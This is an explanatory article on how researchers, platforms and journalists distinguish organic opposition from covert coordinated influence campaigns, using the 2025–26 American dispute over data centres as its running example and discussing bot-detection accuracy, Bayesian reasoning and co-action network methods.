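# Telling organic backlash from coordinated influence in AI policy debates

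## Organic, organised and covert: what has to be told apart

In the study of influence campaigns, attribution means judging whether people coordinated an activity and, if so, who was behind it. In debates over artificial intelligence (AI), the question comes up when criticism of a company or policy rises quickly. Someone claims that a business rival, a wealthy funder or a foreign state organised the criticism, and the critics deny it. Researchers, technology companies and journalists try to settle such disputes by comparing messages, looking for accounts that act together, examining material from inside an operation and tracing money.

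The running example here is the American dispute over data centres, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI systems. In August 2025 the news site Heatmap found registered voters evenly split over having one built nearby. By May 2026 support had fallen to 21 per cent and opposition had reached 71 per cent (Masley 2026, *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*). Early that May, officials in Box Elder County, Utah, approved the Stratos Project, a planned 40,000-acre data centre, and hundreds of people gathered to protest. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and the project's lead investor, then accused two Utah organisations of working for the Chinese government, according to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum blamed foreign money the same month. In early June a House committee asked the FBI and White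 House advisers for a briefing. Days later OpenAI said it had banned a cluster of probably Chinese accounts that had posed as Americans and written posts against data centres. In late August the social network X disclosed that a suspected Chinese bot farm of 200,000 accounts included about 200 posting on the same theme (Walker 2026, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*). O'Leary later said that he had "no evidence" for his accusation, and he now faces a defamation suit (Richards 2026, *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*).

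### The terms

Opposition is organic when people hold the view themselves and nobody directs or pays them to express it. It is organised when people openly plan together to press a view, as unions, residents' groups and petition backers do. Opposition is often both. Alliance for a Better Utah, one of the organisations O'Leary accused, has filed a lawsuit on behalf of five Box Elder residents who say they were not adequately consulted about Stratos. The group has staff and a communications director, but the residents' grievance is still their own. Matching placards or a shared script for telephoning a senator are therefore poor evidence that the people using them are insincere.

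A covert campaign is coordinated activity that hides who is behind it or who is taking part. A sponsor can stay hidden while real people speak publicly, or the operators can invent the people who appear to be speaking.

Astroturfing is a covert campaign made to look like spontaneous support from ordinary people. The word plays on "grass roots" and on AstroTurf, the artificial grass of the Houston Astrodome. Merriam-Webster's *astroturfing* entry quotes a magazine article that credits Lloyd Bentsen, a Texas senator, with coining it in 1985, though Word Histories' *'Astroturf'* (2021) traces the joke back to 1972, when the essayist Sam Smith compared Democratic presidential hopefuls to AstroTurf salesmen. Bentsen was talking about insurers, who had spent more than $5 million and generated 1.6 million pieces of mail to lawmakers against a plan to tax fringe benefits and the growing value of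 life insurance policies. The insurers had prompted the letters, but many of the senders may have been policyholders who did not want to pay the tax, and Bentsen easily worked out where the mail came from. Whether this was astroturfing by the definition above depends on how far the insurers hid their part in it.

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is the platforms' term for groups of accounts that act together while misleading others about who they are. Facebook brought the term into general use in 2018, and its head of cybersecurity policy, Nathaniel Gleicher (2018), explained it in a video that December. Under Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019), the company removes an operation for how its accounts behave, regardless of who runs them or what they post. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, adds the condition that fake accounts be central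 to the operation.

Because of that last condition, astroturfing and coordinated inauthentic behaviour overlap, but each can occur without the other. A developer that secretly paid real residents to praise its project at a council meeting would be astroturfing without using any fake accounts. The operators whom OpenAI banned in June also asked ChatGPT for comments insulting Li Ying, a Chinese dissident. A batch of fake accounts posting such insults would be coordinated and inauthentic, but its operators would not necessarily be faking a popular movement.

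### Coordination, inauthenticity and harm

Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2025) describe coordination, inauthenticity and harm as "distinct and orthogonal" concepts in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, a study of posts about the 2019 British general election. Any one of them can be present or absent regardless of the others, so they are not increasing degrees of a single offence.

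Coordination, authenticity and harm vary separately. An open residents' group that asks forty members to email the same commissioner on the same morning is coordinated and authentic. One person who poses as a nurse on a single account under an invented name is inauthentic but coordinates with nobody. A paid network of accounts posing as Americans is both coordinated and inauthentic. Cinelli and colleagues compare trolls who gang up to harass someone with online fan communities that promote a favourite singer. Both groups run their accounts by hand and act together, but only the trolls do damage. A deceptive paid network may do very little harm if nobody reads it.

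Whether a post is true is a separate question from who is behind it. Richards went through the foreign posts that Alethea, a Washington company that tracks influence operations, had collected for an analysis of the data-centre debate. He found that most of them translated, reposted or re-edited the work of American journalists and researchers, such as thermal images of data centres that the broadcaster PBS had aired. An account can lie about who runs it and still post something accurate, so showing that an account is fake does not refute its posts, and an accurate post does not show that the account is genuine.

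The boundaries between these categories are also blurred. Coordination and authenticity are "matters of degree", the legal scholar evelyn douek wrote in a Slate essay excerpted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020), and she expected all kinds of actors to exploit the ambiguity. In 2020, for example, fans of Korean pop music and teenagers on TikTok reserved tickets to a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then stayed away, The Intercept (2020) reported. They were real people with a real opinion, but their reservations were a pretence. Later that year, Twitter and Facebook suspended or removed accounts tied to Turning Point Action, a conservative youth organisation, after the Washington Post exposed a broad commenting effort that the group had led. WIRED's *What Even Is ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior’ on Platforms?* discusses the episode.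 A party volunteer who posts talking points under her own name is doing something similar. The difference is whether readers could tell that an organisation was steering the comments.

Academic researchers use "coordinated" in a weaker sense than politicians do, which causes a lot of confusion. Cinelli and colleagues use it to mean an unexpected or exceptional similarity between users, whether or not those users agreed to act together. They measure it by how often two accounts share the same posts. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), who reuse the British election data in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, say that their labels capture only coordinated behaviour, because the data cannot establish whether the accounts are authentic. They add that users also converge on the same behaviour independently, through memes and viral trends.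 A journalist who reads "coordinated accounts" in such a paper and writes "organised campaign" has added a claim that the researchers did not make.

### Four questions in one accusation

Burgum told his audience in May, "It's not organic and local, some of this is foreign-sourced dark money." That charge raises at least four separate questions: whether people coordinated, whether they hid it, who directed it, and whether it changed anything. Burgum also goes from a claim about "some of this" to a conclusion about all of it. If a foreign foundation had given money to one environmental group, the residents at a county meeting would still be local, and the group might have opposed the project anyway.

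Coordination, concealment and direction are separate questions, and evidence that a campaign is coordinated and concealed may not show who directs it. In July 2018 Facebook removed 32 pages and accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour but declined to say which group or country was responsible. Alex Stamos, then its chief security officer, explained in a post that Facebook (2018) later republished that companies and governments both find it difficult to link such activity publicly to a particular organisation or government.

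People often wrongly infer who directs a covert account from where it operates. In Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026), pro-AI groups point to a Facebook account named "Indiana Life", which has 44,000 followers, repeatedly warns that data centres will hurt the state, and operates from Bangladesh. The name misleads readers about who is writing, but the location does not show that China is paying for the page, and someone could run the same page to make money from clicks. Renée DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* makes a similar point about networks run from China. She helped to analyse dozens of such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that has since closed. Login records and internet addresses might convince a platform that people were running a network from China, she writes, without establishing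 whether the government directed it or what it was trying to achieve.

The ChatGPT accounts are one of the few cases where investigators could address all four questions. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the operators worked together and posed as Americans from varied backgrounds. They probably belonged to a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments among its clients. The chain of direction therefore had at least two links, and OpenAI did not trace it to the national leadership. On the last question, OpenAI found no meaningful breakout, the term for a covert campaign's message spreading beyond its own accounts to real audiences.

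Whether a campaign changed anything is the hardest of the four questions to answer, because it requires a comparison with what people would have thought without it. DiResta's rule is that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact." A University of Pennsylvania survey in early August put opposition to local data centres at 61 per cent, up 12 points since a survey in February and March. Foreign accounts were posting during that period, but electricity bills, noise and water use were also in the American news, and the poll alone cannot separate their effects.

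Real grievance and fake accounts usually occupy the same debate. The operators in the OpenAI case took a legitimate regional newspaper's reporting on electricity prices, asked for comic strips about it, and posted the results next to links to genuine news stories. Their method depended on a complaint that Americans already had. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that the Chinese operation had tried to interfere in it. Evidence of one therefore doesn't rule out the other. Elena Schlossberg, an activist against data centres in northern Virginia, told Axios she knows the opposition is organic because she talks to people all over the country who want help. Those conversations are good evidence that many sincere opponents exist, but they don't show who runs an account on X. Likewise, a county commissioner can't learn anything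 about the people in the room from the discovery of 200 fake accounts.

### Who is involved

Residents are the visible part of the opposition to data centres. They attend the hearings, and they would live with the noise and the power lines. Environmental groups such as Greenpeace USA campaign alongside them with national staff and donors, so these groups tend to attract the accusations about money. In spring 2026 the American Energy Institute claimed to have traced at least $39 million in foreign funding to 12 organisations that oppose data centres, a figure Cowboy State Daily (2026) reported without verifying. Fox News reported a similar claim about the Sierra Club Foundation and two other funds, but noted that it was unclear whether the donors meant the money for fighting data centres.

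AI-safety nonprofits press for rules against catastrophic misuse of AI and against humans losing control of it. Data centres are not their main concern. Many of them rely on a small number of large philanthropic donors, so their opponents can make the same accusation against them, naming a rich funder instead of a foreign state.

The AI companies, which need the data centres, are on the other side, along with the trade associations and political committees that argue for them. NetChoice is a trade association for technology firms. The Coalition for Affordability & Prosperity opposes regulation of data centres, and Innovation Council Action, founded by the former Trump White House official Taylor Budowich, promotes AI. People from all three told Axios in June that foreign accounts were spreading hostility to data centres, or that the public was especially open to disinformation about them.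 The pro-AI groups admitted that they could not say precisely how many of the posts came from China or its proxies.

Foreign states take part both openly and covertly. State media in China, Russia and Iran publish under their own names, and much of what they print about American data centres comes from American reporting. Covert work often goes through contractors, as the OpenAI case suggests, so a commercial firm with its own motives stands between the government and the posts.

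Most of the investigators have something at stake. OpenAI and X can see login data that outsiders cannot, but OpenAI needs data centres for its products, and X belongs to Elon Musk, whose AI businesses need them too. Alethea sells threat intelligence to clients. In an analysis that became the basis of a prominent New York Times article in July, it warned of "stalled permits" and abandoned projects if foreign activity went unchecked, yet it told Richards that the analysis "does not attempt to measure impact." University teams have less to gain. The Stanford group published more than 70 analyses of covert networks between 2019 and 2024, many of them using data from platforms, which have since mostly stopped sharing it. The Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University still tracks foreign campaigns. Its co-director, Darren Linvill, told NPR in June that his team had looked for a Chinese effort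 against data centres and "haven't found much", though he could not rule out that China was quietly paying influencers.

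## Why independent critics often sound alike

Hundreds of people who have never been in contact can make the same complaint in the same week, some of them in the same words. This is common, but accusations of covert influence often begin with such similarities. Anyone who wants to use similarity as evidence has to know how often it occurs without coordination.

### How people converge without planning to

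Independent critics often sound alike because they are reacting to the same event. When a county approves a data centre or a utility raises its prices, the people affected hear about it within days and respond soon after. Records of private behaviour show how sharp this effect can be. In *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, Elmas (2026) analysed the logs of Botometer, a free website built by Indiana University researchers that scores how automated a Twitter account looks. On 5 August 2022, 217 people used it to check the account of Elon Musk, who was trying to abandon his purchase of Twitter and had cited the number of bots on it. Another 161 did so the next day. Musk's countersuit against the company dominated the news that week. Through most of 2021, by contrast, there were at most 34 occasions a month when an account drew five or more such checks in a day.

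People also learn about an event from the same few places, and they pick up the wording along with the facts. In his article on the data-centre backlash, Masley traces the complaint about water, which he writes is the biggest issue people say they have with data centres. Google searches for "AI water" first spiked in May 2025. Bloomberg had published a story on the subject early that month, and the New York Times followed shortly afterwards. When Masley talked with people about data centres and water, someone almost always brought up one of those two articles. The claim then spread easily to TikTok, where a person can hold a water bottle up to the camera and repeat a statistic.

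Masley thinks much of this reporting was overconfident or clumsy, so he isn't defending the critics when he calls their opposition home-grown. His evidence is fairly thin, though. A search spike and two articles in the same month fit his account but would also fit others, and he acknowledges that his conversations are anecdotes. Tracing a phrase to an American newspaper also doesn't establish who repeated it later, as the OpenAI case showed.

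In May 2026 the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an American think tank, claimed in a report that a network of US media outlets and nonprofits with ties to Beijing was seeding arguments against data centres. Masley found that almost all of the network's material on data centres dated from mid-2025 or later. By then local opponents had already blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects, and electricity bills were a national story, so the outlets probably didn't originate the arguments, though they may have helped to spread them.

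Critics of data centres can make some of the same arguments without a shared source. Residents near a noisy site that draws as much power as a city will bring up the noise and the power use. Masley says he could have predicted the reaction from his college classmates' attitudes in 2011, before the current building boom. He also notes that about 30 per cent of proposed solar and wind projects are cancelled because of a mix of local opposition, zoning and trouble connecting to the grid. The comparison is rough because he doesn't separate the three causes, but it suggests that data centres may not face unusual resistance for new construction.

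Much of the exact repetition comes from people copying each other. Facebook once had no share button, so popular messages included instructions to copy and paste them. *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (2014) draws a family tree of one such political message, which it calls "no one should", as it passed from user to user. Some people pasted it exactly and others altered it, by accident or on purpose. *Content analysis of Persian/Farsi Tweets during COVID-19 pandemic in Iran using NLP* (2020) examines a sample of identical tweets from different users, which the researchers had suspected were part of an organised effort. Mostly, one person had posted something and others had pasted it a few hours later. The paper found no sign that the copied tweets were particularly likely to be misinformation, or that people were copying from accounts with more followers.

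Recommendation algorithms strengthen the effect because they show users more of whatever already gets a response, and people who earn money from attention then produce more of it. The technology site 404 Media found hundreds of Facebook pages with names like "Life in Texas" and "History of Wisconsin" posting versions of one AI-generated picture. It shows a field where a farmer has supposedly mowed a message refusing to give up an inch to a data centre. The pages adapt the picture to each state, adding bourbon and horses for Kentucky. The reporter could not establish who runs the pages, but they follow the same pattern as earlier spam schemes that made money from advertisements and links.

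These pages aren't independent critics. Many list the same contact email, so a few operators may run a large number of them. But the operators seem to have chosen the subject because it sells, and thousands of users liked the pictures for their own reasons.

Critics can also sound alike because organisers give them template text. The UK government's *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence* found that many respondents to its public consultation on the subject repeated or adapted template letters that interested organisations and individuals had distributed. About a quarter of the responses, over 3,000 of just over 11,500, drew on templates, according to *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Officials read every response individually. The respondents included individual artists and performers whose work AI companies might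 use for training.

### Altman and the Codex posts

A crowd of online posters can look fake even to someone with good reason to believe it is real. In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reading a Reddit forum for users of Claude Code, a programming tool made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. So many people had posted that they had switched to Codex, OpenAI's competing tool, that one user jokingly asked whether it was possible to switch without posting about it, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Says Bots Are Making Social Media Feel 'Fake'*.

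Altman wrote on X that he had assumed "it's all fake/bots", even though he knew that Codex was growing strongly and that the trend was real. *Sam Altman says people are starting to talk like AI* (Lake, 2025) quotes his reasons. He said that real people had picked up the phrasing of chatbots, that very active internet users drift together "in very correlated ways", that online enthusiasm swings between extremes, and that platforms reward whatever gets engagement. He also said that other companies had astroturfed OpenAI, which had made him "extra sensitive to it", though he offered no evidence of the astroturfing. He thought there were probably some bots as well.

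Most items on his list are ordinary reasons why people come to sound alike. His case is unusual because the posts praised his own product, so he had no motive to dismiss them, and he could compare them with his company's growth figures. Someone outside OpenAI who read the same forum could have judged the posts only by how similar they sounded. The growth figures don't prove that every post was genuine, since a popular product can attract fake praise too.

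### How much a resemblance proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far a resemblance should move an observer. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 5 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 19. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

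The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if there is a covert campaign, divided by the probability of seeing it if there isn't. The starting probability, or prior, should reflect how common covert campaigns are among surges of this kind.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a covert campaign is behind some criticism, then notices that many of the critics use a phrase from a newspaper headline. She estimates the probability of this at 0.9 if there is a campaign and 0.6 if there isn't, since ordinary readers of the newspaper would often borrow the phrase too. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, so the odds of a campaign rise from 1 to 19 to 1.5 to 19. The shared phrase therefore raises her estimate only slightly, from 5 to about 7 per cent.

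Now suppose that the posts share a strange mistake, such as a wrong figure, that she can't find in any public source. Perhaps 5 in 100 covert campaigns would produce such a mistake, but independent writers would share one in perhaps 1 in 1,000 cases. The ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.001, or 50, so odds of 1 to 19 become 50 to 19, a probability of about 72 per cent. Evidence can therefore be strong even if most covert campaigns would never produce it, as long as it is much rarer among independent writers.

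All of these numbers are invented to show the arithmetic, and the answer also depends heavily on the prior:

| What the posts share | Probability with a covert campaign | Probability without one | Likelihood ratio | Result from a 1% prior | Result from a 5% prior | Result from a 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A phrase from a headline | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5% | 7% | 27% |
| A rare error with no public source | 0.05 | 0.001 | 50 | 34% | 72% | 93% |
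| The same error after a popular post has spread it | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.7 | 2% | 8% | 29% |

A shared error is evidence of a common source, but that source may be public. 404 Media describes a Facebook page for University of Alabama football fans that told the story of an Alabama mother and daughter who turned down $26 million for their 1,200-acre farm. The daughter, Delsia Bare, and the offer are real, but the farm is in Kentucky. If a dozen accounts repeated the story with the farm in Alabama, they would very likely have got it from the same place, but they could all be football fans who had believed the page. Before treating a shared error as a sign that someone is secretly directing the writers, an investigator has to look for a public post they could have copied.

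An analyst can also go wrong by counting one clue several times. If she finds ten shared phrases and multiplies the ratio of 1.5 for each, she gets about 58, which would raise a 5 per cent prior to 75 per cent. That calculation is valid only if each phrase is separate evidence. If all ten come from the same article, a reader who borrowed one is likely to have borrowed others, so the ten together may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

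The hypothesis also has to be specific. OpenAI and X have already shown that some covert accounts post against data centres, so the analyst should ask whether a particular set of posts comes from a covert campaign.

An organised campaign can mislead the analyst too. Five hundred identical letters are very strong evidence that someone wrote a template, but little evidence of whether that person was hiding, because open and covert campaigns both produce identical letters. The obvious next step is to search for the template. If it is on a union's website under the union's name, the campaign was open.

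In December 2025, more than 230 groups signed an open letter asking Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for one 107 days later. The Bitcoin Policy Institute wrote in a report that this kind of efficiency typically distinguishes coordinated advocacy from spontaneous opposition. Masley replied that three and a half months is a long time. Neither claim is well supported without data on how quickly senators usually act on open letters. Any letter signed by that many groups is coordinated by definition, and this one was coordinated publicly.

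The least informative similarities are those that a shared event or newspaper could easily produce, such as the same topic, obvious objection, headline phrase, or hashtag on the day of a vote. Long identical passages are informative if nobody can find a public template. The strongest textual clues are details that the writers are unlikely to have found separately, such as an error with no public source, or wording that appears before its source document was public. Shared contact details, such as the same email address on several Facebook pages, can be stronger still, although they are evidence of a common operator and not of the operator's motive.

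### What researchers have measured

Replacing the invented probabilities with real ones is hard, but there are some figures for known covert campaigns. *Unmasking information manipulation* (2023) searched for copied, reworded and translated text in data that Twitter had released about a Venezuelan influence operation. It found abnormal duplication in 177 of the 239 accounts, or 74 per cent, but the duplicates came to only 2,159 tweets, about 10 per cent of those examined. The paper used a cautious threshold to avoid false matches, so the true share may be higher. Even so, somebody who read a single tweet from the operation would usually have seen nothing copied, though a search of an account's whole history would usually have found a match.

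There is little data on how often ordinary people duplicate each other's messages. The study of Persian tweets found that innocent copying happens but didn't measure how often, and almost nobody has measured it for AI policy. The British consultation gives a figure, a quarter of responses, but that describes letters to a government office, where organisers routinely hand out templates, so it can't be applied to posts on X or speeches at a county hearing in Utah. There seems to be no published estimate of how often independent opponents of data centres use the same phrases. An analyst who calls their messages suspiciously similar is therefore guessing how likely that similarity would be without coordination, which is half of the likelihood ratio.

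Researchers can fill the gap by collecting ordinary accounts along with the suspicious ones. For each state-backed campaign, the data that Di Marco and colleagues used include a control group of users who posted with the same hashtags at around the same time. Measuring how often these users repeat one another would give the missing figure for that topic.

### When a detector flags an account

The same arithmetic applies to a single account. If 1 per cent of 10,000 accounts are fake, a detector that catches 95 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of real accounts will flag 95 fake accounts and 495 real ones. Only about 16 per cent of the flagged accounts are fake. If 15 per cent of all the accounts were fake, about 77 per cent of those flagged by the same detector would be fake.

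Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer, a bot-detection tool that hundreds of academic studies had used. They collected its scores every day for three months in 2019 for 4,134 accounts, including American and German politicians and self-declared bots. They resampled the data so that 15 per cent of accounts were bots, the share that Botometer's makers had estimated for Twitter as a whole. With the strict cut-off used in an earlier study of German elections, 41 per cent of the flagged accounts were human, and the tool missed about 80 per cent of the bots. In a set that combined German politicians with mostly English-language bots, 76 per cent of the flagged accounts were human.

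The usual measure of accuracy, which is how well a detector ranks bots above humans, hardly changed when the two researchers varied the share of bots. Someone who read only that number would have missed the problem. The researchers also checked the 27 politicians whom Botometer had wrongly flagged at the strict cut-off. One had set up her account to repeat her Facebook posts, and most of the others had inactive accounts.

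In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) report that Botometer scored 47 per cent of the members of Congress on Twitter as probable bots in April 2018. A year later the figure was 0.4 per cent, and they suspected that Botometer's makers had added the politicians to its training data. They also repeated a study that had classified 9.9 per cent of the followers of German parties as bots. Using the same cut-off 20 months later, they got 51.8 per cent. They examined 109 of those accounts by hand and found no bots. More than a fifth had posted only one tweet.

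They then inspected accounts from a published study of vaccine discussion, whose lead researcher had shared his list of bots. Of the 121 accounts they could examine, 116 belonged to people or organisations, including several paediatricians, and showed no automation. From this they concluded that the whole field was "fundamentally flawed". They also pointed out that counting flagged accounts can't establish how many bots there are, because a researcher can produce almost any number by moving the cut-off.

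In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) defended the field against Gallwitz and Kreil's criticism. They have a stake in the dispute, since two of them, Yang and Menczer, also worked on Botometer. They objected that Gallwitz and Kreil had tested one tool but condemned dozens. They also said the critics had ignored suspended accounts or treated them as human, and had counted automated news feeds as human although Botometer's makers count any partly automated account as a bot.

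These objections to the sweeping conclusion are fair, but they don't justify the vaccine figures. Only five of the 121 accounts checked had any automation, by any definition. Another 11 had disappeared before anyone could check them, and even if all of them were bots, 88 per cent of all 132 accounts would still be false alarms. Cresci and colleagues also criticised their own side, especially detectors that learn the quirks of old data sets, and they recommend that researchers always check some results by hand. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had given the same advice.

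Later work has mostly confirmed that detectors perform poorly on new data. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays and Schutzman (2023) showed that simple rules using only a handful of features score almost as well as sophisticated tools on most of the standard data sets. They concluded that the high scores came from how the data had been collected and labelled, and the tools did poorly on accounts from other sources. Cresci and colleagues replied that the study had tested only one family of methods.

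More recently, *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) drew on a five-day experiment on a mock social network with 305 accounts. Eighty of them were bots that had learned by trial and error to spread a message while avoiding a detector. The team ran ten versions of existing detectors on the data without retraining them, and between 35 and 56 per cent of the accounts each version flagged were bots. One version flagged every account and was right 51 per cent of the time, so about half of the accounts in that comparison must have been bots, and most of the detectors did no better than flagging accounts at random.

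The human participants did somewhat better. When the team pooled their reports and gave more weight to the more accurate reporters, 67 per cent of the accounts this identified were bots, though the figure is probably too high because the weights came from the same experiment. Bots made up 26 per cent of all accounts and 47 per cent of those with exactly one report, a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. If that ratio held on a platform where 1 per cent of accounts were bots, a single report would raise the probability that an account was a bot to about 2.4 per cent. Six of the seven accounts with four reports were bots, but that is too few accounts to give a reliable rate.

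Some new detectors do much better in published tests, but they could still flag mostly real people where bots are rare. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, trained one on details that are hard to fake, such as an account's age and its number of followers. In a collection of 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43 per cent of which were bots, 93 per cent of the accounts it flagged were bots, compared with 78 per cent for a version that looked only at text. The published figures imply that the history-based detector wrongly flags about 5 per cent of real people, and the text-based one about 14 per cent. Where 1 per cent of accounts are bots, about 15 per cent of the accounts flagged by the history-based detector would be bots, and about 4 per cent of those flagged by the text-based one.

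The real people in that collection were also unrepresentative. Forty-six per cent had Twitter's verification badge, which the detector could use as a clue, compared with 0.35 per cent of the general sample of Twitter users that Elmas assembled. The human accounts in Katyal's data look much more like a senator's account than like one a resident opened last month to complain about a substation.

Elmas's logs also give some idea of how often a crowd is right about a suspicious account. He identified 801 accounts that at least five different people had checked on the same day. By August 2026, X had suspended 22.3 per cent of them, compared with an estimated 12.9 per cent of all checked accounts. The crowd's suspicions evidently had some basis, but X had not suspended most of the accounts, and it suspends people for reasons other than automation and misses some bots. The accounts with the lowest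 bot scores in this group were mostly replying to other people, often in long arguments. Elmas suggests that when a crowd checks a combative stranger, the stranger is usually human.

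## Finding coordinated accounts from their behaviour

A single account gives an investigator little evidence, so most researchers now look for groups of accounts that repeatedly do the same things at the same times. Someone who runs fifty accounts has to decide what all of them will post, which often creates a pattern that shows only when the accounts are compared.

### From shared actions to a suspicious group

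The standard method has four steps. Suppose an analyst has collected a month of posts about data centres. She chooses an action to track, such as sharing a link. She connects any two accounts that shared the same link within, say, five minutes of each other, and strengthens the connection each time they do it again. She discards the weak connections, which are likely to be coincidences. Finally, she runs a program that finds groups of accounts with many more connections to each other than to everyone else.

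The map of connections is a co-action network. *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) defines a co-action as an action of the same type by two users, such as reposting the same post or using the same hashtag. Most studies track only one type. Mannocci and colleagues compared several types in two Twitter datasets and found that using only one can hide important groups. It is also hard to know in advance which type will be most informative. An analyst who requires accounts to match on every type of action might find almost none.

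An analyst's choices at each step largely decide which accounts she flags. In their study of the 2019 British election, Cinelli and colleagues ranked pairs of accounts by how similar their reposts were, and treated every account in the top 1 per cent of pairs as coordinated. They sensibly gave less weight to posts that very many people had shared. But there is always a top 1 per cent, even among accounts that have never coordinated. Programs that search for densely connected groups have the same weakness, because they will divide even a random network into groups.

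### How much coincidence to expect

Two accounts posting within a minute of each other once is very weak evidence that they are coordinated. If 10,000 people who have no contact with one another each post once at a random moment in the day, any two of them have about a 1 in 720 chance of posting within 60 seconds of each other. But 10,000 accounts form almost 50 million pairs, so about 69,000 pairs will post that close together by chance.

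Repeated coincidences are much stronger evidence of coordination than single ones. If the same people each post once a day at a random time, only about 96 pairs will coincide on both of two days. Over three days, the chance that any pair will coincide every day is about one in eight.

But people don't post at random times. Suppose all 10,000 post during the same two hours each day because a county board is meeting then. Even without coordination, about 830,000 pairs will coincide on the first day and about 230 on all three days. So three coincidences, which would be striking if people posted around the clock, are unremarkable among people watching the same meeting.

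An analyst needs a null model, a statistical description of how accounts would behave if they were not coordinating. She can get one by observing ordinary accounts or simulating them.

### Comparing suspects with ordinary users

The best-known early work on the subject studied the South Korean secret service's attempt to influence the country's 2012 elections through Twitter accounts that posed as ordinary citizens. The same researchers later extended their method to the campaigns that Twitter had exposed, for a total of 46 including the Korean one. In *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) flagged an account if it posted or reposted exactly the same message as another account within a short time, preferably one minute.

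Schoch and colleagues expected coordination to show in accounts' behaviour because of how influence campaigns employ people. Workers paid to run fake accounts have little reason to write something original for each one, and their employer can't easily check how hard they work, so they copy and paste. They also tend to keep office hours. In the campaigns the study examined, posting dropped at weekends, or on Fridays in Muslim-majority countries.

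On average, 74 per cent of the accounts in a campaign had posted or reposted in step with another account. The one-minute rule caught more than 80 per cent of the accounts in the Russian Internet Research Agency's operation aimed at Americans, and wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of a comparison group of Twitter users in the United States.

That error rate came from a test with as many ordinary accounts as fake ones. If only 1 per cent of 10,000 accounts belonged to a campaign, the rule would flag about 80 campaign accounts and 99 ordinary ones at the same rates. The error rate would probably rise too, because one match is enough to flag an account and more accounts mean more chances of a match. The rule would also miss a campaign that never repeats a message exactly.

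Comparison with ordinary accounts can also show that an apparent pattern of coordination isn't real. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations*, studied accounts that Twitter had linked to governments. They reported that operations run by 13 states had worked together, and described two pairs in detail, Cuba with Venezuela and Russia with Iran. Their evidence was that accounts from different states reposted, replied to, mentioned and quoted one another. They assumed that every such contact between two state-backed accounts was coordinated.

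In *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) checked this claim against ordinary users who discussed the same topics in the same period. They looked at reposts and replies between states, and at five kinds of similarity: reposting the same posts, sharing the same links, using the same hashtags, reposting an account within ten seconds, and writing similar text.

They gave each account a suspiciousness score for reposts and replies. The score is the share of the account's activity that went to the other state, multiplied by the ratio of those contacts to the number of posts the other state's accounts had published. An account that made 20 reposts, 10 of them from a foreign operation that published only 100 posts, scores 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. An account that made 2,000 reposts, 10 of them from an operation with 10,000 posts, scores 0.005 × 0.001, which is 10,000 times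 lower. The score is high when a fairly inactive account directs much of its activity at a small campaign, which is harder to explain by chance.

When Pantè and colleagues drew maps of the connections between states, some pairs looked suspicious, including Russia, China and Iran. They then ran 197 statistical tests of whether the state-backed accounts scored higher than the ordinary ones. The state-backed accounts came out ahead in only nine comparisons, and none of the nine differences was statistically significant. The lowest p-value was 0.39. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if chance alone were at work, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.)

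Two of the nine comparisons, one for reposts and one for replies, paired the joint Egyptian and Emirati operation with the Qatari one. Wang and colleagues mention that Twitter had described the Egyptian and Emirati accounts as targeting Qatar, so some of the replies between the two operations may have been attacks.

The tests don't rule out cooperation between states, because they compare whole groups of accounts and could miss a few cooperating accounts among thousands of others. The ordinary users may also be a poor match, since researchers chose them by hashtag, which can bring in conversations that are too broad or too narrow. But Wang and colleagues had no comparison group, and the pattern they took for strategy was no stronger than the one among ordinary users.

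### Testing each pair of accounts

Simulation is the other way to estimate what chance would produce. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) use it to turn the search for coordinated accounts into a formal statistical test, then examine when such a test can succeed.

One method compares the timing of two accounts that acted on the same item, for example by sharing the same link. Each time one account acted, the analyst measures how long the other took to act next, then averages these gaps. The analyst then redraws the times at random 100 times according to a null model and counts how often the random average is as short as the real one. If that happens 4 times, the p-value is (4 + 1) ÷ (100 + 1), or about 0.05. The analyst doesn't have to choose a time window.

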